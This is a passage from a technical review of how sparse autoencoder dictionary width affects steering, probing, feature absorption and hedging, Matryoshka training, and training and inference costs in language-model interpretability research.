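The scores give only a rough idea of whether the wider dictionary steers more cleanly overall. Duan ranked the latents in three ways at each width, and the resulting groups aren't random samples of their dictionaries. Averaged over the three groups at each width, stability was about 0.21 in the narrower dictionary and 0.24 in the wider one, so the wider dictionary's latents had slightly more consistent effects. At either width, though, most of the change in the output varied from passage to passage. Average collateral was also higher in the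 wider dictionary, at about 0.26 compared with 0.25, but this comparison isn't reliable because Duan widened the SAE at layer 20 along with the one at layer 16, so the two scores count changes in different sets of latents.

Another limit is that the steering was very weak. With the wider dictionary, it changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of only about 0.0007. This means that at most about 2% of the probability moved between tokens, which is too little to change much of what the model writes. Side effects could differ at the strengths people use to change a model's behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen used much stronger steering and couldn't steer the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope SAEs.

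Width had almost no effect on steering in one comparison on images. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAE latents to steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measures how often CLIP then classifies an image correctly. With 64 active latents, accuracy was 64.54% whether the SAE had 4 or 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. With 128 active latents, accuracy was 64.61% at 4 times and 64.56% at 8 times. These comparisons hold sparsity fixed, which many others don't. But the method needs no labels and doesn't involve finding a latent for a particular concept, so the results don't cover the step where a wide dictionary could cause the most trouble.

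The calculation for combined latents may also explain why greater width weakened edits to first-letter latents but slightly raised the score on RAVEL, where an edit can change any number of latents.

### Removing 90% of the latents

The most striking result in favour of smaller dictionaries comes from a study that didn't set out to vary width. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, hoping that SAEs trained from different random starts would learn more of the same latents. It worked, but it also eliminated most of the dictionary. They used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k=40$, trained on layer 3 of the very small Pythia 70M. All 16,384 latents survived without the penalty, and 1,699 survived with it. (They count a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions are reasonably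 well aligned, rather than by how often it activates.)

To test steering, they sampled 300 surviving latents from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and steered with each latent that got a valid description on three prompts. A second language model judged whether the steered text was more closely related to the description than the unsteered text was. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) without the penalty and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

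The number of attempts differs because only 185 of the 300 latents from the penalised SAE got a valid description, compared with all 300 from the other. Jedryszek and Crook note that the doubling applies only to latents with descriptions. If each latent without one counts as three failures, the penalised SAE's success rate is 72 in 900, or 8.0%. The difference from the other SAE's 6.3% could then be due to chance. The more relevant rate depends on how the user chooses latents. Someone who chooses them by their descriptions would never try the 115 without one, so the higher rate is closer to what that person would see.

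A dictionary can have a higher success rate but fewer latents that work. Multiplying each rate by the number of surviving latents gives the equivalent of about 1,040 successful latents in the large dictionary and 136 in the small one. Many of the 1,040 may be near-copies, but the larger dictionary could still be better for a user who wants a particular concept and can test many latents.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a more suitable number of latents. They suggest that the penalty removes weak or redundant directions that would otherwise interfere with steering. Interference is an unlikely explanation, because their method adds only one latent's direction to the activation. Removing poor latents would raise the success rate even without interference, since a random sample would contain fewer of them. Descriptions also became better guides to steering,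 though the correlation between a latent's interpretability score and its success was still weak, rising from 0.06 to 0.14.

The penalty may also have changed the latents that survived, so dictionary size alone may not explain the result. Separating the two effects would require an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents, trained without the penalty and steered in the same way. Jedryszek and Crook left that comparison to future work.

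## How sparsity and training method change the effect of width

Two SAEs of the same width can learn quite different latents, depending on the training loss and on L0, the number of latents active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0, and that an SAE trained below it learns the wrong latents. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and pick a value between about 20 and 200.

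### When too few latents may be active

The French and cooking example shows how this can happen. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for French, $(1,0)$, and one for cooking, $(0,1)$, but only one of them can be active at a time. A token with both concepts at strength 1 has the activation $(1,1)$, so the SAE leaves out one concept and has a squared error of 1.

Now tilt the cooking latent towards French by an angle $\theta$. Tokens about cooking alone gain an error of $\sin^2\theta$, while the error on tokens with both concepts falls to $1-\sin 2\theta$. If $p_c$ is the share of tokens with cooking alone and $p_b$ the share with both, the expected error is

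$$p_c\sin^2\theta + p_b\,(1-\sin 2\theta), \qquad \text{smallest when}\quad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_b}{p_c}$$

If the concepts overlap at all, some tilt reduces the error. When $p_b$ and $p_c$ are equal, the best angle is about 32 degrees and the cooking latent becomes $(0.53,\,0.85)$. This reduces the error by 62%, but the dictionary no longer has a latent that represents cooking alone.

If two latents can be active at once, the correct dictionary has no error, which removes the incentive to tilt. Adding a third latent along $(1,1)$ also removes that incentive, even if only one latent can be active at a time. Widening can therefore restore the cooking latent when L0 is too low, but the new latent then represents a combination of the two concepts. With a higher L0, the new latent could represent a new concept instead.

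Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations built from five concepts, each present 40% of the time, for an average of two at once. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each mixed in some of the first. When they made the correlations negative, those latents mixed in a negative amount of it. Similarly, an SAE trained on a language model might have a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter concept, just because the two rarely occur together.

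They also built a larger example with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. Only the SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the correct latents. Many latents were still correct at 18, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of concepts. At an L0 of 5, the mixtures had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions, so ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at that L0 would favor the wrong dictionary.

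### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows how many concepts are present on a token in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. A clean latent's direction should have little overlap with most activations, because its concept is usually absent. A mixed latent overlaps with activations that contain any of its parts. They take a batch of $B$ tokens, compute the overlap of every activation with every decoder direction,

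$$z_i(x) = (x-b_{\text{dec}})\cdot d_i$$

and sort all the values from largest to smallest. Their score is the value at position $nB$, where $n$ is far above any plausible L0. In the 50-concept example, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with $n$ set to about half the width. The score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes also did best at an L0 of roughly 200. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where much of the evidence on width was collected, they estimate the right L0 is between 200 and 250. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

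The match with probing is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse for probing, but weaker evidence that a single L0 is correct. In an SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to get cleaner while others became more mixed, so the best L0 may differ between latents. It also differs between tasks. Karvonen and colleagues found that an L0 above 400 worked better on TPP and RAVEL, while a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

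### Comparing widths at the wrong L0

Suppose a study compares a narrow SAE with an L0 of 50 and a wide one with an L0 of 150. If both values are too low, the wide SAE's latents will be less mixed because its L0 is higher, but the study will attribute the improvement to width. If the wide SAE has the lower L0 instead, the extra mixing in its latents could hide a real benefit of width.

Holding L0 fixed doesn't fully solve this, because if L0 is too low at every width, the study measures how well each dictionary performs with too few active latents. This may have happened in the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, where the general latent for "a" words broke up at intermediate widths with 32 active latents but not with 128.

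The right L0 may also rise with width. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and a dictionary has one latent for each of the most common concepts. Going from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents then raises the average number of represented concepts per token by about 40%, so an L0 that suits the narrow dictionary would be too low for the wide one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only one width on language models, so nobody has measured this.

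One way around the problem is to compare each method at the L0 that works best for it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* chooses the L0 of its comparison SAEs by single-latent accuracy for the probing tests and by RAVEL score for the RAVEL test.

A suitable penalty may not be enough to recover the right concepts. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs with different widths and penalties on artificial data with 256 known concepts. No run recovered all the concepts, and splitting appeared only with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs. In one series of five penalties, the latents matched the concepts best at the second-strongest penalty. Raising an L1 penalty also doesn't always give a sparser code. The strongest penalty in the series shrank the latents' values but made the code denser, with about 48%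 of latents active.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Concepts also mix when the dictionary has too few latents, however many are allowed to be active. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and demonstrate it with a single latent and two concepts. The general concept is present on 25% of inputs, and the specific one on a fifth of those. With $p_c=0.20$ and $p_b=0.05$, the formula from the cooking example gives an angle of 13 degrees, so the latent should contain about 0.24 times as much of the specific concept as of the general one. They measured a ratio of about a quarter.

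A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the specific concept never appears alone, so including it doesn't make the latent activate more often. A strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing if the two concepts are only loosely correlated. If they tend to exclude each other, the latent takes on a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

Giving the second concept its own latent fixes the loosely correlated and the mutually exclusive cases. When one concept implies the other, though, hedging gives way to absorption:

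| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents | One concept has none | Both concepts have one |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder and decoder both include the specific concept | Encoder switches off for the specific concept |
| Condition | Any correlation | One concept implies the other |
| In a wider dictionary | Less | More |

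This gives users a reason to prefer wide dictionaries, especially for steering, because hedging changes a latent's decoder direction. Absorption makes a general latent miss some inputs it should detect but can leave its decoder direction intact. In the single-latent example, though, only about 5% of the direction's squared length is off target, so mild hedging may do little harm.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its direction that a new latent now supplies. They added a single latent to one SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to detect stylesheet links in web pages. Of the old latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links, lost the most in the new latent's direction.

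Hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. Part of this decline may come from the test itself, which adds 64 latents to each SAE. That enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. L0 affected hedging much less than width did. This result is compatible with the case for a higher L0, because the test detects only mixing that extra latents can undo.

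### The Matryoshka loss

A user who wants both general and specific latents could train several SAEs of different widths. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead put the narrow dictionaries inside the wide one. They give the latents a fixed order and require several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the activation on their own:

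$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. TopK and BatchTopK versions don't need this penalty. For Gemma 2 2B, the prefix sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they reduce the loss most by representing common, general concepts. The last 34,816 contribute only to the full reconstruction and can specialise.

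The "starts with S" example shows why this discourages absorption. Put the general S latent in the first prefix and the latent for "short" in a later one. As before, let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, so that the general latent activates at $1-\delta$ on "short". The full reconstruction is still perfect, but the first prefix now has an error of $1+\delta^2$ on that token. With an L1 penalty on both prefixes, the total loss on "short" is

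$$1+\delta^2+\lambda(3-2\delta)$$

This is smallest at $\delta=\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the general latent loses only a tenth of its activation, instead of all of it, as in an ordinary SAE.

The specific latents can still stop activating if sparsity is enforced too strongly. *HiPACE* (2026) argues that once the general latent is in place, a specific latent activates only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty for one extra active latent. The argument assumes that the first latent has learned the general concept, which the loss alone doesn't guarantee.

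In a small language model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent for female words that also activated on "Lily".

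### Matryoshka scores from 4,000 to 65,000 latents

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs held up better than the six ordinary kinds as width grew:

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs, as width grows | Matryoshka SAEs, as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| SCR, 20 latents ablated | Worse for most | Generally better |

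Bussmann and colleagues report a similar pattern, but the two papers share authors and comparison SAEs, so they aren't independent. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, they measured an absorption score of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE used one latent per first letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE used three.

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well than the BatchTopK SAE, explaining 70% of their variance rather than 72%. At higher values of L0, the two did about equally well when their reconstructions replaced the original activations in the language model. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

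Matryoshka latents also seem less like combinations of one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with widths from 2,304 to 36,864. At the largest width, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. This share rose with width for BatchTopK SAEs but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka SAEs. The tendency of wider SAEs to learn more combinations therefore depends partly on the training loss.

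Karvonen and colleagues found the advantage clearest at 65,000 latents and warned that it may shrink or vanish in narrower SAEs. The advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia 160M, and Bussmann and colleagues saw little difference between SAE types on a model trained to play chess. In *Natural gradient flow*'s probing comparison, Matryoshka SAEs gained no more from extra width than BatchTopK SAEs.

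Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the other SAEs at an L0 above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso place the right L0 for the same layer of Gemma in that range, so Matryoshka training may help partly by compensating for an L0 that is too low.

A test on artificial data with known concepts gives some evidence against that explanation. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 16,384 concepts, many arranged in hierarchies, with an average of 34 present at once. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs learned the best latents overall but did worse at low L0, apparently because many latents died. Their best average F1 was about 0.88, well below the 0.974 of ordinary probes trained with labels. The test used only one width, so it doesn't show how this gap would change in a wider dictionary.

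*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Google trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, unlike the original Gemma Scope SAEs. Google's recommendation of 64,000 or 256,000 latents therefore applies to SAEs trained to resist absorption, and may not suit the original set.

### Problems with nested dictionaries

The inner prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, so they should hedge more. Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and they propose balancing the two by giving the inner prefixes less weight. In a toy example with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave almost perfect latents.

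They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using five prefixes and multiplying the weight by a constant for each smaller prefix. A multiplier of about 0.75 did better on TPP, splitting and sparse probing than either 0, which gives an ordinary SAE, or 1, which gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. At 0.75, the smallest prefix has about a third of the weight of the full dictionary. SCR was better with higher multipliers, and they couldn't explain why. In a similar experiment with 65,000 latents, Bussmann and colleagues also found that the best balance depends on the task: giving the inner prefixes less weight improved the language model's loss but made absorption and SCR worse.

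*SAE++* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also objects that every larger prefix reuses the early latents, so an early latent that helps reconstruction but represents nothing meaningful causes errors at every level. *SAE++* instead learns separate directions for each level. The objection matters most for uses that involve several levels, because the full dictionary contains each latent only once.

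Matryoshka latents may also vary more between training runs. On Pythia 160M, with an L0 of about 32, *Beyond SAEs* reports a consistency score across runs of 0.67 for Matryoshka latents and 0.78 for TopK latents. Users who retrain a dictionary may therefore have to study its latents again.

### A small reusable core

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by looking for latents that stay useful across training runs. They repeat a cycle on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents:

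1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which a small core of latents belongs to every prefix.
2. Score each latent in the core and the first prefix by how strongly it affects the language model's prediction loss.
3. Keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Start again with that set as the core, keeping only its encoder directions.

If $g$ is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the activation, a latent's score on one token is $|f_i(x)\,(g\cdot d_i)|$. Its overall score is the 99th percentile of these values over many tokens, so a latent scores well only if it matters on at least about 1% of them, rather than on a few extreme tokens.

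After seven cycles, the cores from the last two shared 197 latents. New SAEs trained with these latents' directions kept using them, while SAEs given random directions instead almost stopped using those. The SAEs trained with the core directions did better than standard Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and RAVEL, but their interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values.

The core's small size, only 0.3% of the dictionary, doesn't show that the other latents are dispensable. Only latents in the core and the first prefix could qualify, which favours general concepts over the rare ones that a wide dictionary adds. The size of the core also depends on sparsity. In shorter trials, many latents carried over from cycle to cycle when 160 or 320 were active, but few did with 20 to 80 active, and training could collapse with 640. Martin-Linares and Ling tested only one width, so it isn't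 known whether a wider dictionary would have a larger core or only more latents outside it.

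## What a million-latent dictionary costs to train and use

An SAE with a million latents has more weights than the small language model it describes. Each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, both as long as the activation, so an SAE of width $M$ on activations of $n$ numbers has about $2Mn$ weights. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, where $n$ is 2,304, a dictionary of $2^{20}$ latents has

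$$2 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \times 2{,}304 \approx 4.8 \text{ billion}$$

weights. The whole model has 2.6 billion. Dictionaries this wide for the residual stream at all 26 layers would have about 126 billion.

### Training compute and storage

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. An SAE trained on $T$ tokens therefore needs about $12MnT$ operations. The table applies this to Gemma Scope's SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with memory counted at two bytes per weight:

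| Latents | Weights | Memory | Training tokens | Operations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{14}$ | 75 million | 0.15 GB | 4 billion | $1.8\times10^{18}$ | 1 |
| $2^{17}$ | 604 million | 1.2 GB | 8 billion | $2.9\times10^{19}$ | 16 |
| $2^{20}$ | 4.8 billion | 9.7 GB | 16 billion | $4.6\times10^{20}$ | 256 |

The widest SAE has 64 times as many latents as the narrowest, and Google trained it on four times as many tokens, so training it took 256 times as much compute. With that compute, Google could have trained SAEs with 16,384 latents at all three sites in every layer of the model, at three sparsity levels each, with some left over.

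The ratio is smaller if the activations also have to be generated. Running Gemma 2 2B takes about 5 billion operations per token, or half that if the run stops at layer 12. Training the narrow SAE takes 0.45 billion operations per token, and training the wide one takes 29 billion. With a full run of the model included, the wide SAE takes about 6 times as much compute as the narrow one. Below roughly 190,000 latents, running the language model takes more compute than training the SAE.

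Google saved the activations to disk to avoid computing them repeatedly. Lieberum and colleagues report that 8 billion tokens at one site in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB, and the whole suite about 20 PiB. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Training also requires fast reads, because an SAE is so shallow that it processes data very quickly. A single SAE on the 9B model needs more than 1 GiB per second, so several training jobs shared each stream of data.

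A training batch took 45 milliseconds at a width of 131,000 on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's AI processors. If batches had the usual 4,096 activations, 8 billion tokens would take about a day. At the same efficiency, a million-latent SAE trained on 16 billion tokens would take about 16 days. Google used newer chips for some of its widest SAEs. Memory is also an obstacle, because training stores each weight, its gradient and the two running averages normally kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. At 32-bit precision, these take up about 77 GB for the million-latent SAE on the 2B model, nearly all the memory of an 80 GB H100 GPU.

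The full suite took over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, or about 15% of the compute that trained Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). Even so, Google trained million-latent SAEs at only three layers of each of the two smaller models. Its second suite was larger, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). That total includes models that span several layers, which are especially resource-intensive. Million-latent SAEs were again rare. McDougall and colleagues list them for the residual stream at four layers of each model, while most sites got only SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 latents.

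Academic experiments are much smaller. For an audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs on 300 million tokens each, which took about three hours per SAE on one H100.

### What ten times the compute buys

Gao and colleagues measured the lowest reconstruction error they could reach on GPT-4 for a given amount of SAE training compute:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the second term by $10^{-0.084}\approx 0.82$, which removes about 18% of the error that compute can reduce. Halving that part of the error takes about 3,800 times the compute. The formula gives an error of 0.31 at one ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute and 0.24 at one hundred-thousandth. If the SAE used as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, far more than OpenAI tried, the error would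 still be about 0.15.

The floor of 0.09 is lower than the floors of about 0.2 in OpenAI's formula for width and sparsity. All of these floors are extrapolated from curves, so none is a firm limit.

Gao and colleagues themselves call this way of choosing a width "arguably unprincipled", because people train SAEs for their latents, and a wide dictionary can lower the error without improving the latents. Their alternative is to train each SAE until it stops improving. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small, where $n$ is now the number of latents. Since the compute per token is proportional to $n$, total compute on GPT-4 grows as $n^{1.65}$, and doubling the width takes about 3.1 times as much. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that as the compute budget grows, the best number of latents rises somewhat faster than the best number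 of training steps, which is compatible with this result.

By OpenAI's rule, going from $2^{14}$ to $2^{20}$ latents requires about 15 times as many tokens. Google used four times as many, so the widest Gemma Scope SAEs may be further from convergence than the narrowest, unless the narrowest needed fewer than 4 billion tokens. The rule also can't hold at every width, because if tokens keep growing more slowly than latents, each latent eventually has almost no examples to learn from. Once tokens have to grow in proportion to latents, doubling the width takes four times as much training compute.

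### Dead latents

All these resource requirements scale with the number of latents trained, including dead latents, which contribute nothing. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were alive, so Anthropic trained 2.8 latents for every one it could use. OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents had more live latents at about half the width, because only 7% were dead. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in tests on GPT-2 small.

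A latent dies because the ordinary loss trains only active latents. Once it stops activating, it gets no gradient and recovers only if changes elsewhere in the SAE happen to reactivate it. The first of OpenAI's two remedies was to initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. A latent then responds to the same direction that it adds to the output, so its early contributions are more likely to help. If the two directions were unrelated, the latent would often add something irrelevant, and training would tend to switch it off.

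The second remedy gives dead latents a job. If $e = x-\hat{x}$ is what the SAE failed to reconstruct, the 512 or so dead latents with the highest values try to reconstruct $e$. Calling their attempt $\hat{e}$, the full loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually $1/32$. In the French and cooking example, where a dictionary without a French latent leaves an error of $(3,0)$, the extra term pulls a dead latent towards the missing direction, $(1,0)$. It adds only about 10% to the cost of training, because the SAE has already computed the dead latents' values.

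*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies the same extra loss to SAEs on a weather-forecasting model. But the SAEs with the lowest L0 (the fewest active latents) took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially at large widths, and some never revived all of them.

Dead latents, which never activate, waste training compute. But deleting them after training doesn't change the output, so a user could store Anthropic's largest dictionary as 12 million latents.

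### Memory, labels and search

A trained SAE is practical to run at moderate widths. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that an encoder for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents takes up about 0.9 GB and runs alongside the model on a single 48 GB GPU. That size is at 16-bit precision, which Lieberum and colleagues found does almost no harm to the reconstructions. With a million latents, the same encoder would take up about 7.5 GB. Computing every latent at that width for one layer of Gemma 2 2B takes about 4.8 billion operations per token, which nearly doubles the computation needed to run the model.

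Few applications need every latent. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent's value depends only on its own encoder direction, bias and threshold. Monitoring one latent therefore takes a single dot product, as with a linear probe, and the rest of the dictionary can be discarded. TopK SAEs are less convenient because whether a latent stays active depends on all the others. Steering by adding a direction also needs only one vector of a few thousand numbers. For these uses, the dictionary's width affects how much work it takes to find the right latent, but not how much it takes to use it.

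Finding a particular latent usually starts with labels, which a language model writes after reading passages that activate each latent. With 20 passages of 100 tokens per latent, the model must read about 2 billion tokens to label a million latents. Passages are also harder to collect for rarer latents. Finding 20 examples for a latent that activates once in 10 million tokens takes about 200 million tokens of text.

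Checking the labels can cost more than writing them. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a common test, even though the latent doesn't activate on most uses of the word. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Catching such labels requires testing them on text where the latent should not activate, which they found "extremely expensive" with GPT-4 as the judge.

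"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" used a method that takes less compute and needs no language model to write labels. For each example, the method finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates the latent to at least half its original strength, then tests which tokens it can replace with a wildcard. This produces a set of short patterns that a computer can check quickly. Wider and sparser SAEs were the easiest to describe this way, but the method captures only very simple patterns. When GPT-2 ran with latent values predicted from the patterns, most of what the SAE had reconstructed was lost, and GPT-2 did slightly better at best than a model that predicts each token from the one before.

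A user with a particular behaviour in mind can skip labelling the whole dictionary. Gao and colleagues write a prompt, choose some next tokens that show the behaviour and some that don't, and compute the gradient $g$ of the difference between their scores with respect to the activation. Each latent then gets a score of

$$f_i(x)\,(g\cdot d_i)$$

which estimates how much it contributes to the behaviour on that prompt. Only active latents can score above or below zero, so the user has perhaps a hundred candidates to look at, whether the dictionary has 16,000 latents or a million. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 latents, this quickly turned up a latent for profanity. Clamping it to negative values made the model swear much less, though it sometimes still copied swearing from the prompt.

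The search covers only the prompts a user tries. If a wide dictionary has split a concept among fifty latents, one prompt may reveal only two of them, and the user needs many varied prompts to find the rest. Greater width therefore makes it harder to remove a concept, and better hardware doesn't help much.

### Cheaper encoders

A training step consists of six large computations, five of which need only the $k$ active latents per token. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip the inactive latents, which in theory reduces training compute by up to a factor of six. The remaining computation is the encoder's first pass, which must compare the activation with every latent to find the active ones. OpenAI also had to split its 16-million-latent SAE into 512 parts.

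Mudide and colleagues reduce this first pass with Switch SAEs. They divide the dictionary into $N$ smaller SAEs, called experts, and train a small router to send each activation to one of them. The cost of training on a batch of $D$ activations falls from $12MnD$ to about

$$\frac{12MnD}{N}$$

For example, with 24,576 latents and 32 experts, the encoder computes 768 latents per token. Another loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts.

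On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. With up to 128 experts, they mostly did better than ReLU SAEs of the same width while using up to 128 times fewer operations per activation. They did worse than TopK SAEs of the same width, although the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, the Switch SAE left 4.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.9% for the TopK SAE. The losses were larger on attention and MLP outputs. Switch SAEs save computation but not storage, because all the experts' weights still have to be kept.

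Their main side effect is duplication. Between 5% and 10% of latents had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAEs. If the router sends recipes to one expert and legal texts to another, each expert needs its own latent for French, and neither latent activates on all French text. This resembles the kind of feature splitting that hurts single-latent probes, except that here the design makes it unavoidable. Mudide and colleagues didn't test probing or steering, but they note that duplicates could make steering harder.

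Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Beyond Redundancy*, where a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents failed to beat a TopK SAE with only 768 at equal compute. But their experts were much smaller, with 768 latents each, compared with 24,576 each in Mudide and colleagues' equal-compute test. Xu and colleagues blame duplication and propose activating several experts at once, with all of their latents competing for the same $k$ places. They also amplify the differences between latents within an expert. Together, these changes cut reconstruction error by 24% and redundancy by 99% compared with earlier designs that use experts. GPT-2's prediction loss improved much less clearly, and they tested only one layer of that model.

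Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, build each latent from two simpler units. The encoder computes the units in pairs of small groups, one with $a$ units and the other with $b$. Each latent combines one unit from each group, so $a+b$ units yield $ab$ latents. The latent's value is $\sqrt{uv}$ when the unit values $u$ and $v$ are both positive, and zero otherwise. With $a=b=4$, eight units give 16 latents, which halves the size of the encoder. The decoder stays the same size, so the total number of weights falls by only a quarter.

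On Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, this design saved more than 40% of the encoder's operations with a loss of under 1% in explained variance. Absorption tended to fall. Kurochkin and colleagues tested widths only up to 65,536, so the savings at a million latents are unknown. The design also works inside a Switch SAE, which could combine the two savings. Google hasn't adopted either design for its public suites, and McDougall and colleagues say they are "less excited" about research into new SAE architectures than about using SAEs on real tasks.

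### What the extra compute has bought

Training on less text may be the easiest way to reduce compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that BeFOND, with 524,288 latents, matched Gemma Scope's single-latent probing score after about 6 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Google used. BeFOND saves much less compute than that ratio suggests, because its repeated rounds of inference and its dictionary updates are computationally intensive.

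Ordinary SAEs in the same comparison needed little data too. Trained on 50 million tokens, they roughly matched Gemma Scope's SAE on single-latent probing, and on RAVEL a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.748 to Gemma Scope's 0.756. The SAEs differ in more than training data, but Google's extra tokens seem to have improved these scores very little. More data could matter more for rare concepts, which these tests don't include. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens appears about five times in 50 million, which is probably too few for an SAE to learn it.

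In the same experiments, every SAE trained on the same number of tokens, so going from 16,384 to 524,288 latents took 32 times as much SAE compute. Over that range, the BatchTopK SAEs gained 0.6 percentage points in single-latent accuracy and rose from 0.729 to 0.748 on RAVEL. All of the RAVEL gain came by 131,072 latents.

Gemma Scope's 256-fold increase in compute does not seem worthwhile for common concepts. Greater width had almost no effect on probes that use many latents, and it generally made removing a concept using only a few latents harder. Reconstruction did improve, with the error at $k=32$ falling by about 30% over that range of widths according to OpenAI's formula.

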